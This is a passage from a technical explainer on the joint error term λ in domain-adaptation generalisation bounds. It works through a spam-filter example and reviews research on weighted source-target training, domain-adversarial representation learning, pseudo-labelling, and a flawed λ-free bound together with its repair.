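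The weight ratio is the only condition in the middle column that concerns inputs alone. Urner shows that finite unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it over a suitably limited family of sets, such as boxes. The other conditions all involve labels, including at least some target labels, so they have to come from knowledge of the task.

### Averaging over plausible labels

A guarantee that must hold for every possible labelling gives an absurd labelling as much weight as a likely one. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replace the worst case with an average. They assume that the learner knows a *prior*, a probability distribution over combinations of source distribution, target distribution and labelling function. After seeing the data, the learner computes the probability of each label for each target input. The best possible learner always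 outputs the more probable label, and its expected error is the average probability of the less probable label.

Dong and colleagues assume covariate shift, but the same calculation works for the three cases in the opening table. If the cases are equally likely, label 1 has probability 2/3 for target inputs below 0.8 and 1/3 for those above. The rule t = 0.8 is then the best choice, with an expected error of 1/3. The rule t = 0.5, which fits the source perfectly, has an expected error of 0.43.

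Suppose instead that we use experience with similar tasks to assign the three cases probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The best rule is then t = 0.5, with an expected error of 0.095, and the expected value of λ falls from 0.27 to 0.07. The same data fit all three cases equally well, so they do not change the probabilities, and the expected λ comes entirely from the prior.

To measure how hard a task is, Dong and colleagues propose the *posterior target label uncertainty* U, the average entropy of the label over target inputs. Entropy is 0 when the label is certain and 1 bit when two labels are equally likely. For two labels, they prove that every learner's expected error is at least U²/4 + R², where R is the expected error of the best learner. In the equal-odds example, U is 0.92 and this lower bound is 0.32, just under the R of 0.33. The bound can never exceed R, and computing U takes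 the same label probabilities as computing R. So for two labels, U summarizes the difficulty but gives no stronger guarantee than R.

One of their examples shows how far the average error can be from the bound. Target inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the true rule is a threshold equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The source covers only the stretches from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, so it contains no information about where the threshold is. The best guess is 0, and its average error is 0.25. If the source extends inwards to −0.5 and 0.5, it reveals the exact threshold half of the time, and the average error falls to about 0.06. Since H contains the true rule, λ is 0 in both versions. For a rule with no source error, the bound therefore equals the half-divergence, which is 1 in the first version and 2/3 in the second.

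The averages are much lower partly because they are weaker guarantees. In the first version, the guess at 0 has an error of 0.5 if the true threshold is at either end, which may be the case for a user with only one target domain.

Unlabelled data can even determine λ if the prior connects the position of the target inputs with their labels. Suppose we know that the true threshold always lies in the middle of the target inputs. In the opening example, we could then infer from the unlabelled sample that the threshold is 1 and λ is 0.5. Dong and colleagues give a similar two-dimensional example, in which the best learner makes no mistakes although the half-divergence is 1.

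This approach requires more prior knowledge than any method in the table, because it needs a full probability distribution over the labellings, not just a list of which ones are possible. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often can't specify such a distribution precisely. The email provider might build a rough prior by checking how often a filter trained on some past users worked for others, but it would be a poor guide to a new user with different tastes.

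## What do labelled target examples reveal about the joint error?

Unlabelled mail can't determine λ, so the email provider might ask the new user to mark some messages. But as Ben-David and colleagues pointed out in 2010, anyone with enough target labels to estimate the target error of h* accurately "would not need to adapt a source classifier in the first place".

### Testing a classifier without λ

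Suppose the new user marks 1,000 randomly chosen messages. The provider can run its trained filter on them and count the mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its expected value. Here it implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of mistakes among n messages is within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true target error. For 1,000 messages and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.043, and for 100 messages it is 0.14. The formula contains no divergence, no VC dimension and no λ. It does require that the provider chose the filter before looking at these labels. If the provider tests 100 filters on the same 1,000 messages and wants all the margins to hold at once, the margin grows to 0.064.

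Using the same labels to estimate λ would usually give a worse answer, because the estimate would have its own sampling error and the bound would then add the source error and the divergence to that estimate.

But a test doesn't show why a filter did badly. If the filter is wrong about 30% of the new mail, H may still contain one that suits everyone, as it contained the shape rule when the colour rule failed, and training on both source and target mail might find it. Or the users may want different things done with the same message, in which case the new user needs a separate filter. The main use of λ is to diagnose such failures. A small λ suggests the first explanation, while a large λ means that no single filter in H does well on both source and target mail.

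The test result already narrows λ down. Rearranging the earlier limits on target error gives

ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) − ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) ≤ λ ≤ ε_T(h) + ε_S(h).

For the filter "at least 4", with a target error of 0.3, no source error and a half-divergence of 0.2, λ must lie between 0.1 and 0.3, and its actual value is 0.1. The half-divergence is often underestimated, which can make the lower limit too high. When the domains are easy to tell apart, the half-divergence is close to 1 and the lower limit falls to zero or below.

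Source data can still be useful when λ is large. Blitzer and colleagues mention in a footnote the case where the source label is 1 exactly when the target label is 0. A filter trained on the source would do badly on the target, but a few labelled target messages would show that the labels are reversed, and the provider could keep the filter and flip its predictions.

### Training one classifier on both domains

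The usual way to estimate λ is to train a single classifier on labelled examples from both domains, measure its error on held-out examples from each, and add the two errors.

The two domains must count equally in training, whatever their sample sizes. Suppose the provider has 5,000 marked messages from the existing users and 500 from the new one. The rule "at least 4" misclassifies about 150 messages, all from the new user, while "at least 5" misclassifies about 500, all from the old users. A learner that minimises total mistakes picks "at least 4", and the estimate of λ is 0.3, three times what it should be. If each of the new user's messages counts ten times, the learner picks "at least 5" and the estimate is 0.1.

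Even with the right weights, the held-out estimate of λ tends to be too high, because no classifier in H has a combined error below λ and the learner may not find the best one. Zhao and colleagues remark that computing λ, like computing the divergence, is usually intractable for practical classes such as linear classifiers. For λ, though, a poor search only makes the bound looser. The proof works with any classifier in H in place of h*, so the bound still holds with the trained classifier's combined error, apart from the sampling error in measuring it.

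Reporting the training error instead biases the estimate downwards. With 1,600 word counts and 800 messages from each mailbox, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels. If the labels were coin tosses, the estimate would be 0, although the true λ is 1. The errors of h* on the two samples add up to λ on average, and the classifier that fits the samples best cannot have a larger sum. If the learner fails to find that classifier, this biases the estimate upwards, so the training error may be above or below λ.

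It is therefore much easier to show that λ is small than that it is large. One classifier that does well on held-out examples from both domains is enough to show that it is small. To show that it is large, one has to rule out every classifier in H, and the number of labels needed grows with the VC dimension. For linear classifiers on 1,600 features, the worst-case sampling formula that Ben-David and colleagues gave in 2006 requires about 6.4 million labelled target examples to ensure, with 95% confidence, that no classifier's true target error is more than 0.1 below its error on the sample. If several good learners all fail to find a classifier that does well on both domains, that is reasonable evidence, but not proof, that λ is large.

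Training a separate classifier for each domain helps to identify the cause of a large joint error. If the separate classifiers do no better than the joint one, the cause is noise or a poor hypothesis class. If they do much better, the domains conflict. This comparison can mislead when there are few target labels, because the separate target classifier may do poorly only for lack of data.

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, estimated λ in this way for about 12,000 image classifiers. They trained the classifiers on source data only, using rotated handwritten digits and two other image collections. For each classifier, they then trained a single model for both domains on its features and measured that model's error. The bound was far above the true target error because of the divergence, not λ. In most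 cases the features would have supported a good joint classifier.

Although λ was small, the bound ranked the networks much less accurately without it. Removing λ lowered the rank correlation between the bound and the target error, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, from 0.509 to 0.152 for one version of the HΔH-divergence and from 0.215 to 0.027 for the plain H-divergence. Vedantam and colleagues don't find this very surprising, since λ uses target labels. With those same labels, one could measure each network's target error directly. The source error alone had a correlation of 0.712, so adding the rest of the bound made the ranking worse, even with λ measured.

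Each of these estimates applies only to the features used to compute it. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment in which λ was much higher on the features of a network trained for adaptation than on those of an ordinary pre-trained network.

### An estimator without a hypothesis class

Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2019), in *On the analysis of adaptability in multi-source domain adaptation*, proposed a different estimator for several source domains and a target with a few labels. Their method doesn't search a hypothesis class. A later survey by Redko and colleagues describes the paper as the first analysis of *consistent* estimation of λ, meaning estimation that approaches the right value as the samples grow, but the quantity it estimates is different from the λ in the bound.

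The method treats a labelling function as mass spread over the inputs and scaled to total 1, so label probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 on four inputs become 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. A hypothesis is also a distribution of mass. Its error is its squared Wasserstein distance from the labelling function, which is the smallest possible sum of mass moved times squared distance when rearranging one distribution to match the other. The ideal joint hypothesis is the distribution with the smallest total error against all the labelling functions, called their *barycentre*, and the new λ is that total.

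In the mailbox, the existing users' labels put half the mass at score 4 and half at score 5, while the new user's labels put all of it at 5. The barycentre has half its mass at 4.5 and half at 5. Each domain reaches it by moving half its mass half a point, a mean squared distance of 0.125, so the total for both domains is 0.25. If the users agreed, the total would be 0. It is in squared score points, so it can't replace λ in the bound, where λ is a share of messages.

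Scaling the labels also discards information. Suppose two users get the same mail, and each message has a 0.9 probability of being spam for the first user and a 0.1 probability for the second. After scaling, both labelling functions spread the same mass evenly over the messages, so the cost is 0, although the joint error is 1.

Another problem with the sample version is that it gives each sampled input mass according to its label. Common inputs therefore collect more mass than rare ones, and in the limit the method compares how each user's spam is distributed over the scores. In the mailbox, a quarter of the existing users' spam scores 4 and the rest scores 5. All the new user's spam scores 5, and the total cost is 0.125. If the new user also labelled messages scoring 4 as spam, 60% of the new user's spam would score 4 and the cost would rise to 0.175, though the joint error would fall to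 0. The estimate approaches the paper's λ only if the inputs are evenly spread.

The paper's guarantees bound its λ by the estimate plus a correction. They assume that the labelling functions are random draws from one parametric family and that each has a smooth density. With one feature, the correction shrinks as the samples grow, but part of it remains unless the number of source domains grows too. With k features, the theorem also requires single-peaked, roughly bell-shaped barycentres, and the correction shrinks at best like n^(−1/k). At that rate, halving the correction with ten features takes about a thousand times as many labelled examples. The target sample has to grow as well, because the correction averages over all the domains.

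In the experiments, the estimate rose when the source and target labels conflicted. One experiment used two source domains, 600 labelled source points and 40 labelled target points. The estimate was 0.008 when the target labels matched the source labels and 0.056 when they were reversed, while the distance between the inputs hardly changed. Reversing the labels on nearly the same inputs puts the joint error close to 1, so 0.056 is far too low as a measure of the joint error and is useful only for comparison with other estimates.

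Another experiment used points in two interlocking crescents, one for each label. It had five source domains and a target with the same shape, rotated by 0 to 360 degrees. The target had 20 labelled points. As the rotation changed, the estimate rose and fell with the target error of a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the sources. Two measures of distance between the source and target inputs didn't follow the error, because beyond 90 degrees the target points move closer to source points with the opposite label.

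That comparison favours the estimator, since the distances were computed without labels. A fair comparison would use the labels too, by running the nearest-neighbour classifier on the 20 labelled target points and counting its mistakes. The resulting error estimate would have a margin of 0.30 at 95% confidence, which is wide but small enough to distinguish an error near 0 from one near 1.

### Training on a weighted mix

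The provider could also use the new user's labels to train the filter. The 2010 paper analyses a learner that minimises a weighted sum of the two training errors,

α × (target error) + (1 − α) × (source error),

with α between 0 and 1. The weight α decides how much λ matters. For any classifier h, the weighted error differs from the target error by (1 − α) times the gap between its source and target errors, and that gap is at most ½ d_HΔH + λ. In the mailbox with α = ½, the filter "at least 4" has a weighted error of 0.15 and a target error of 0.3. The difference of 0.15 is exactly half of 0.2 + 0.1.

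Let the learner have n_S labelled source examples and n_T labelled target examples, m in total, and let ĥ be the classifier with the lowest weighted training error. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

**ε_T(ĥ) ≤ min_{h in H} ε_T(h) + 4 √(α²/n_T + (1 − α)²/n_S) · √(2d ln(2(m + 1)) + 2 ln(8/δ)) + 2(1 − α)(½ d_HΔH + λ).**

The published form replaces the divergence with its estimate and a correction. The proof switches between target error and weighted error twice, once for ĥ and once for the best target classifier, which is why the last term contains a 2.

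The middle term is the sampling error. The last term is a bias and contains no sample sizes, so with unlimited source data, (1 − α)²/n_S goes to zero but 2(1 − α)λ remains. The only way to reduce that remaining term is to shift weight to the target, where the sampling error is larger because labels are scarce.

To find the best α, Ben-David and colleagues drop the constants and logarithms and write A for the total divergence, ½ d_HΔH + λ. The excess over the best target error is then roughly

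2√d · √(α²/n_T + (1 − α)²/n_S) + 2(1 − α)A.

With unlimited source data, this is a straight line in α. It starts at 2A when the learner uses only source data and ends at 2√(d/n_T) when it uses only target data. Using only target data is therefore better once n_T exceeds d/A². The same threshold holds for smaller source samples.

Their example has a VC dimension of 1,601 and takes λ as zero, so the total divergence is just the estimated distance between DVD and clothing reviews, which is 0.715 on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold is 1,601/0.715², or about 3,130 clothing reviews. Beyond that, the best choice under the formula is to ignore the DVD reviews, however many there are. The table repeats the calculation for the other products in the experiment and adds a λ of 0.1.

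| Source, with clothing as target | Estimated distance | Threshold if λ = 0 | Threshold if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.78 | 2,630 | 2,070 |
| DVDs | 0.715 | 3,130 | 2,410 |
| Electronics | 0.447 | 8,010 | 5,350 |
| Kitchen goods | 0.336 | 14,180 | 8,420 |

The joint error affects the threshold most when the domains are similar, lowering it by 23% for DVDs and by 41% for kitchen goods. If the source and target inputs had the same distribution, source data would always be worth using when λ was 0, but with a λ of 0.1 the threshold would be about 160,000 labelled target examples.

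Below the threshold, λ has less effect on the choice of α. With 2,500 DVD reviews and 1,000 clothing reviews, the best α is 0.53, so each clothing review counts nearly three times as much as a DVD review. A λ of 0.1 raises the best α only to 0.58. The provider could also try several values of α and compare the resulting filters on held-out target messages, without estimating λ.

When n_T is below d/A², the formula from Ben-David and colleagues always favours giving the source sample some weight, though the best amount may be tiny. Moving a small weight w from target to source lowers the sampling error by about 2w√(d/n_T), because the noise from the source enters only through w². The bias rises by 2wA, which is less than that reduction for such n_T. The formula therefore doesn't support the second threshold they describe, below which a source sample is too small to be worth using even when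 target labels are scarce.

The numbers are very rough. At the threshold of 3,130, where the two guarantees become equal, the formula allows the target error to exceed the best possible by 2A = 1.43. No error can exceed 1, so both guarantees are useless there. With the theorem's full constants, the threshold would be over 300,000.

Label noise also distorts the threshold. For the identical mailboxes with one label in ten wrong, λ is 0.2 and the divergence is 0. With a VC dimension of 1,601, the formula implies ignoring the existing users' mail after about 40,000 messages from the new user, even though each old message is as useful as a new one. In the theorem, all of λ counts as bias from using the source, but only conflict can cause such bias. Redko and colleagues mention work by Hanneke and Kpotufe (2019) on the best rates that any learner can achieve with mixed samples.

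### Predicted and measured curves

The Amazon experiment compared the approximate formula with measured error curves. For each value of α, the researchers trained a linear classifier on clothing reviews and reviews of another product, scaling the loss on each review so that the two domains had the weights set by α. They then plotted the classifier's error on clothing reviews against α. In the 2007 version, Blitzer and colleagues varied the source product in one set of curves, the number of clothing reviews from 250 to 2,000 in another, and the number of DVD reviews from 250 to 2,500 in a third.

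The predicted and measured curves had similar shapes, falling and then rising as α increased. In every case, the α that minimised the formula also gave a low measured error. More clothing reviews lowered the error and raised the best α.

This is decent evidence for the trade-off the theorem describes, partly because the researchers limited their freedom to fit the curves. They replaced the VC dimension with an adjustable constant and used a single value, 1,600, for all 12 predicted curves. They noted that using a different constant for each curve would have given them complete control over where its minimum fell.

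The experiment is weak evidence about λ, which the formula omits as negligible. The paper uses the curves for 2,500 clothing reviews to illustrate the threshold beyond which only target data should count. But 2,500 is below the threshold of 3,130, and with 2,500 DVD reviews as source data, the formula still gives the source about 9% of the weight. A λ of 0.1 would remove the discrepancy by lowering the threshold to 2,410, but so would keeping λ at zero and reducing the constant from 1,600 to below about 1,280.

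## What happens to the joint error when the representation is learned?

The spam filter in the mailbox example works on a fixed score. A neural network instead learns its own features from the raw messages, and researchers have used the bound to decide what kind of features the network should learn. The joint error λ depends on the features, so training can change it.

### The bound as a training objective

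Let φ be a representation and h a classifier that works on its features. For these features the bound is

ε_T(h∘φ) ≤ ε_S(h∘φ) + ½ d_HΔH(φ(S), φ(T)) + λ_φ,

where h∘φ means "compute the features, then classify", and φ(S) and φ(T) are the distributions of source and target features. The first two terms need no target labels, so a network can be trained to make both of them small.

Ganin and co-authors did this in 2016 with the *domain-adversarial neural network*, or DANN. One part of the network computes features, a second predicts the label from them, and a third is a domain classifier. Training adjusts the label predictor and the features to reduce the error on labelled source examples. It also adjusts the domain classifier to tell the domains apart, and the features to make it fail. To get these opposite effects from one training run, DANN reverses the sign of the domain classifier's training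 signal before passing it back to the features. In effect, the features minimise

(source loss) + α × (distance between source and target features),

where α sets how much the distance counts.

Methods of this kind often work. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) reviews results for transfer from plain handwritten digits (MNIST) to digits printed over random photographs (MNIST-M). Training a network on the source alone gave a target accuracy above 55%. Adding unlabelled target images raised it above 80%, and training on labelled target images gave more than 95%.

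The bound justifies the objective only if λ_φ stays small. The bound holds for any fixed φ, but training changes φ and with it λ_φ, the smallest combined error that any h in H can reach on the features φ produces. The objective doesn't use target labels, so λ_φ can rise undetected during training.

Suppose a network replaces the promotional score with a feature that is "low" for scores 1 to 3 and "high" for 4 and 5. The "high" group makes up 0.4 of the existing users' mail and 0.5 of the new user's, so half the divergence falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The filter "flag high" is the same as the old rule "at least 4", so it still has no source error. But the network can no longer express the rule "at least 5", which had the lowest joint error, so λ rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The whole bound therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.4, even though the part the provider can estimate has halved. The filter's target error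 stays at 0.3.

Johansson and colleagues prove the general version. Fixing φ limits the network to a subset of the classifiers it could otherwise represent, so the divergence can't be larger than for the whole network class, and λ_φ can't be smaller than that class's λ. Even so, training may well lower λ_φ if the initial features are bad. Applying the bound to the whole network class instead would make λ constant, but the divergence would also be constant, and probably large, so making the features alike would not lower the bound.

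### The shifted intervals

Mapping every input to the same point makes the domains look identical. Zhao and colleagues set this case aside because such a network would have a high source error, which the objective would penalise. Their main counterexample, by contrast, has zero source error.

Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½ and label 0 below. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½ and label 0 above. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere labels every input in both domains correctly, so the joint error λ is 0 if H contains the intervals.

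Now let φ add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can do better than guessing. Label 1 now belongs to features above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target. At any given point, a classifier's output is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two errors always add up to 1. λ has therefore gone from 0 to 1. A classifier with a source error of 0.1 has a target error of 0.9, and further training on the source makes the target error worse.

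A different map avoids the problem. If φ treats the source as before but sends each target input x to 2 − x, it flips the target as well as moving it, so label 1 lies above ½ in both domains.

| Features | Source error | ½ d_HΔH | λ | Bound | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs, rule "1 between −½ and 1½" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Target shifted, rule "1 above ½" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
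| Target flipped, rule "1 above ½" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shift leaves the bound at 1 but moves all of it from the divergence, which we can estimate from unlabelled data, to the joint error λ, which we can't. The shift and the flip have the same source error and divergence, so the training objective doesn't favour either.

Johansson and colleagues make the same point with an example that amounts to the pictures of circles and squares, with a target that contains only red circles and blue squares. λ is 0 if the network keeps only the shape and 1 if it keeps only the colour. Half of all pictures are square and half are red in both domains, so keeping either feature alone makes the domains identical. Either feature also predicts the source labels perfectly, so training may produce the colour representation even though the shape representation works in both domains.

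Zhao and colleagues also prove a general lower bound: on any features, a classifier's source and target errors add up to at least half the square of the amount by which the label shares differ more than the features do, both measured in Jensen–Shannon distance. The mailboxes show why label shares matter. Spam is 40% of the existing users' mail and 20% of the new user's. If the features had the same distribution in both, every filter would flag the same share of both mailboxes, and its two errors would have to add up to at least 0.2. On the original scores λ is only 0.1, so perfect alignment would at least double it. (The theorem's own floor for this case is about 0.017, so the simple count is much stronger here.)

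Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to transfer between three digit-image datasets whose digit frequencies differ. In all four tasks, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. We would expect this pattern if alignment were raising λ. However, they plotted accuracy rather than λ, and a network that overfitted the source could produce a similar curve.

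### What the features throw away

The shift map loses information because it sends −½ and 1½ to the same point. Johansson and colleagues trace the hidden part of the error to this kind of loss. They assume covariate shift for the raw inputs. If φ is invertible, covariate shift also holds for the features. If φ merges several inputs, the label probability of the merged group depends on how common each input is. Those frequencies can differ between the domains, so covariate shift can fail for the features.

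In the mailbox example, suppose the users agree that scores 4 and 5 are spam, so a filter that flags scores of at least 4 makes no mistakes in either domain. The network then merges scores 1 and 2 into one group and scores 3 and 4 into another. The group with scores 3 and 4 makes up 0.4 of the mail in both domains, but a quarter of it is spam for the existing users and three-quarters is spam for the new user, who gets more mail at score 4 and less at score 3. After the merger, the best filter for the source flags only score 5, with a source error of 0.1 and a target error of 0.3.

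Half the divergence has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1 and the best source error has risen from 0 to 0.1, so the sum of the two visible terms is still 0.2. The joint error λ has risen from 0 to 0.4.

Johansson and colleagues replace λ in their bound with a term η for this loss. It is the filter's target error minus the error it would have if each group of target inputs had the label probabilities found in the source. In the example, the source probabilities would give a target error of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so η is 0.2. Computing η still requires target labels. But because they trace the error to this loss, they suggest keeping the features close to invertible, for instance by also training the network to reconstruct its inputs. They offer this advice as a conjecture. Even features that lose a lot of information can have an η of zero, as long as the loss matters equally in both domains.

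They also object that requiring the two distributions to be equal is too strict. Under covariate shift, it's enough that the source has some examples wherever the target does. A learner can then weight each source example by how common such inputs are in the target relative to the source. Their bound therefore has a *support* term, which counts only target inputs whose density in the source is below a chosen ε. Every score in the mailbox accounts for at least 10% of the existing users' mail, so with ε = 0.1 the support term is zero. If the users agree about score 4, the new bound for the filter "at least 4" is 0, which is the correct value, while the H-divergence bound is 0.2.

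This calculation relies heavily on covariate shift. If the new user wants the shop offers at score 4, it still gives 0 even though the filter's target error is 0.3. The H-divergence bound remains valid here because λ accounts for the disagreement. A small ε also allows large weights, which make the estimates noisy.

To test how much harm forced alignment does, Johansson and colleagues removed some digits from the target while the source kept all ten. When both domains used plain MNIST digits, the source covered the target, so ordinary training on the source should have been enough. DANN got steadily worse as more digits were removed. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when few digits were missing, but once enough were missing it did no better than training on the source alone.

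They then froze DANN's features and fitted a new classifier to the target labels. It did almost as well as a network trained entirely on labelled target images, so they concluded that adversarial training had little effect on how well the target labels could be predicted from the features.

That doesn't show that λ was small. In the shifted intervals, a classifier fitted to the target labels would also be perfect, with the rule "1 below ½", yet λ is 1. The test measures only the smallest target error on the features. It makes it unlikely that DANN did poorly because the features had lost the target's digits altogether, but the domains could still conflict.

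### Measurements on trained features

If alignment were perfect and the source error zero, λ_φ would equal the target error and could be read off a table of accuracies. In practice, alignment is far from perfect. *Transferability vs. Discriminability* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) plots proxy A-distances for two tasks on a scale that starts at 1, so half the distance was apparently still above 0.5 after adversarial training. With a divergence that large, the target error barely constrains λ_φ, and one has to measure it directly by training a joint classifier on labels from both domains.

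Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Adversarial Training*, compared the joint error of features from ResNet-50, an image network pre-trained on ImageNet, with that of features from two adversarial methods, DANN and maximum classifier discrepancy. They used VisDA-2017, which has 12 classes of objects, with about 152,000 computer renderings as the source and about 55,000 real photographs as the target. The joint error was substantially higher for both adversarial methods. They hadn't expected this result, and they suggest that removing the differences between domains also breaks up the structure that separates the classes.

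Chen and colleagues found the same with two tests, and DANN features did worse than ResNet-50 features on both. The first test, which they ran on four transfer tasks from the Office-31 photo collection, compares the distance between classes with the spread within each class. The second measures the error of a small neural network trained as a joint classifier. The published error chart doesn't give exact values, but its scale ends at 0.35. Since λ is twice the average of the source and target errors, it was at most 0.7 for either set of features.

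Comparing DANN's features with pre-trained features can't isolate the effect of alignment, because DANN also trains on source labels, and that alone might make features worse for the target. *Interventional Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses a better baseline, an older network called AlexNet that was also fine-tuned on the source. The joint error was still higher on DANN's features, both for transfer from Amazon to webcam photos and from webcam photos to three other domains. This makes alignment the more likely cause of the higher joint error, assuming the search for a joint classifier worked about equally well on both sets of features.

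In Chen and colleagues' results, target error fell even though λ rose. DANN raised average target accuracy on Office-31 from 76.1% to 82.2%. Adversarial training made the best joint classifier worse but brought the source-trained classifier closer to it, and on these tasks the second effect was larger.

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some classes falls sharply. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* reports that, on VisDA-2017 with a larger ResNet, DANN raised average accuracy from 49.4% to 57.4%, but accuracy on cars fell from 91.7% to 44.3% and accuracy on trucks from 25.9% to 7.8%. One plausible reason is that the network aligned some real vehicles with renderings of the wrong class, as the shift map did with the two halves of the interval. *Interventional Domain Adaptation* also tested DANN's features on domains not used in training. Over four tasks,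 average accuracy on the intended target rose from 87.2% to 92.3%, but on the unseen domains it fell from 81.8% to 80.0%.

### Attempts to keep it low

Chen and colleagues attribute the damage to adversarial training's reliance on the few directions in which the features vary most, since only these are similar in the two domains. This reliance comes at the expense of the weaker directions, which help to separate the classes. Their remedy penalizes the strongest directions in each training batch, and it raised DANN's average accuracy on Office-31 from 82.2% to 87.7%.

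Liu and colleagues keep φ fixed, generate artificial examples in feature space that lie between the source and the target, and train the classifier on those as well. Because φ is fixed, λ_φ can't rise. The distributions of real source and target features are also fixed, and so is the divergence between them, although Liu and colleagues argue that the artificial examples limit it by filling the gap between domains. The source error is the only term of the bound that can still change. The method may well improve target accuracy (they report that it does, on five data sets), but the H-divergence bound doesn't explain why.

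*Interventional Domain Adaptation* tries to align only what matters for the label. It mixes the features of two images of the same class, often from different domains, and trains the network to respond to the mixture as it does to the originals. This is meant to stop whatever differs within a class, such as the background, from affecting the prediction. With the resulting features, the joint error was negligibly higher than the baseline for the transfer from Amazon to webcam photos, and lower for the other task. So λ can fall during training, at least with a method designed to reduce it.

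Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, combine the adversarial objective with contrastive learning, which gives similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. They train the network on unlabelled images from both domains before fitting a classifier to the source labels. This may well keep λ from growing, since features that distinguish individual images are less likely to merge classes.

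However, their theory doesn't show this. To carry the guarantee from source to target, Jiao and colleagues assume that the features have the same distribution in both domains and that each feature value has the same label probabilities in both. Under those assumptions, every classifier has equal source and target errors, so no conflict is possible. The shifted intervals satisfy the first assumption but violate the second as badly as possible. Jiao and colleagues also assume covariate shift for the raw images, but this doesn't guarantee the second assumption, because the features may map different images to the same value.

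Li, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation*, address conflict more directly. They align inputs together with their labels, so source spam would have to resemble target spam, not just target mail in general. They also allow each domain to have classes that the other lacks. The distance they minimise depends on target labels, which their own classifier supplies as *pseudo-labels*. The method alternates between updating the classifier and updating the distance, starting with the target examples on which the classifier is most confident.

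Neither of the 2026 papers lists a measurement of the joint error among its contributions. The joint error would be easy to measure, since image benchmarks such as Office-31 come with target labels and the measurement requires only one more classifier.

Pseudo-labels can't replace that measurement. Suppose we train h on the source, use its outputs on the target as labels, and compute the joint error from them. h makes no mistakes on its own pseudo-labels, so the estimate is at most h's source error, however bad h is on the target. In the shifted intervals, the rule "1 above ½" labels every target input wrongly, yet the estimated joint error is 0 and the true value is 1. For the filter "at least 4" in the original mailbox, the estimate is again 0 and the true value is 0.1.

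Adding the share of target inputs with a wrong pseudo-label to the estimate gives a valid upper limit on λ. But when the pseudo-labels come from h, that share is h's target error, so the bound would only show that the target error is at most itself plus some other terms. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* proves a bound for training with pseudo-labels that includes the pseudo-labels' error rate as a separate term, which is as hard to observe as λ.

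Pseudo-labels are still useful for training when most of them are right. The same paper gets them by clustering the target features, so they can differ from the classifier's outputs and sometimes correct them. It discards images far from every cluster centre, then trains the network to give similar features to images with the same label, in either domain. Average accuracy on VisDA-2017 reached 87.6%, and accuracy on trucks, which DANN almost never recognised, reached 71.8%. The paper also used a linear classifier and the true labels of both domains to measure the joint error, which was significantly lower than on DANN's features.

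## Can another bound do without the joint error?

In the 2019 paper with the shifted intervals, Zhao and colleagues also give a bound meant to be free of λ, which they consider too pessimistic because it adds up errors from both domains. In its place they put the average difference between the labelling functions:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }.

The last term is the one from the L1 bound, combined here with a smaller distance. It depends only on how the labels change, not on H, which the paper presents as an advantage. Under covariate shift this term is zero, and the theorem would then bound the target error using only quantities the email provider can estimate.

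### A theorem that needs one more condition

The paper states this theorem for any function class H, and in that form it is false. Suppose H contains only the rules "always 1" and "always 0", and both domains share a labelling function that gives label 1 to every source input and label 0 to every target input. The rule "always 1" then has source error 0 and target error 1. The divergence is 0 because the two rules disagree on every input in both domains, and the difference between the labelling functions is 0 because the domains share one. The theorem therefore gives an upper bound of 0 on a target error that is actually 1.

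The proof goes wrong in its first step, where it applies a lemma to h and f_T. The lemma limits how much the disagreement between two members of H can change from one domain to the other, but f_T may lie outside H. The 2006 proof of the original bound failed in a similar way, by using a divergence on a set that the divergence doesn't cover. The L1 bound avoids the problem because the L1 distance covers every set.

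The theorem can also fail for a less crude class. Suppose both users of the original mailboxes objected only to scores 2 and 4, and H contained the threshold rules and "never spam". "Never spam" would have a source error of 0.2 and a target error of 0.6. Half the divergence is 0.2 and the users agree on every label, so the theorem would imply a target error of at most 0.4.

The repair is to assume that the labelling functions belong to H. If f_T does, the lemma applies to it and the bound holds with the average over source inputs. If f_S does, the same steps in the other order give the bound with the average over target inputs. Taking the smaller of the two averages requires both. If f_T is only close to some classifier g in H, the bound holds after adding

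E_S|g − f_T| + E_T|g − f_T|.

In the example with two constant rules, this sum is 1 for either choice of g, and the repaired bound for "always 1" is 1, as it should be.

However, the repair removes the advantage over λ. If f_T belongs to H, it is a candidate for the ideal joint hypothesis. Its target error is zero and its source error is E_S|f_S − f_T|, so λ is at most E_S|f_S − f_T|. The same argument works for f_S and the other average, and for the version with g. Under these conditions, the original bound is at least as good as the new one.

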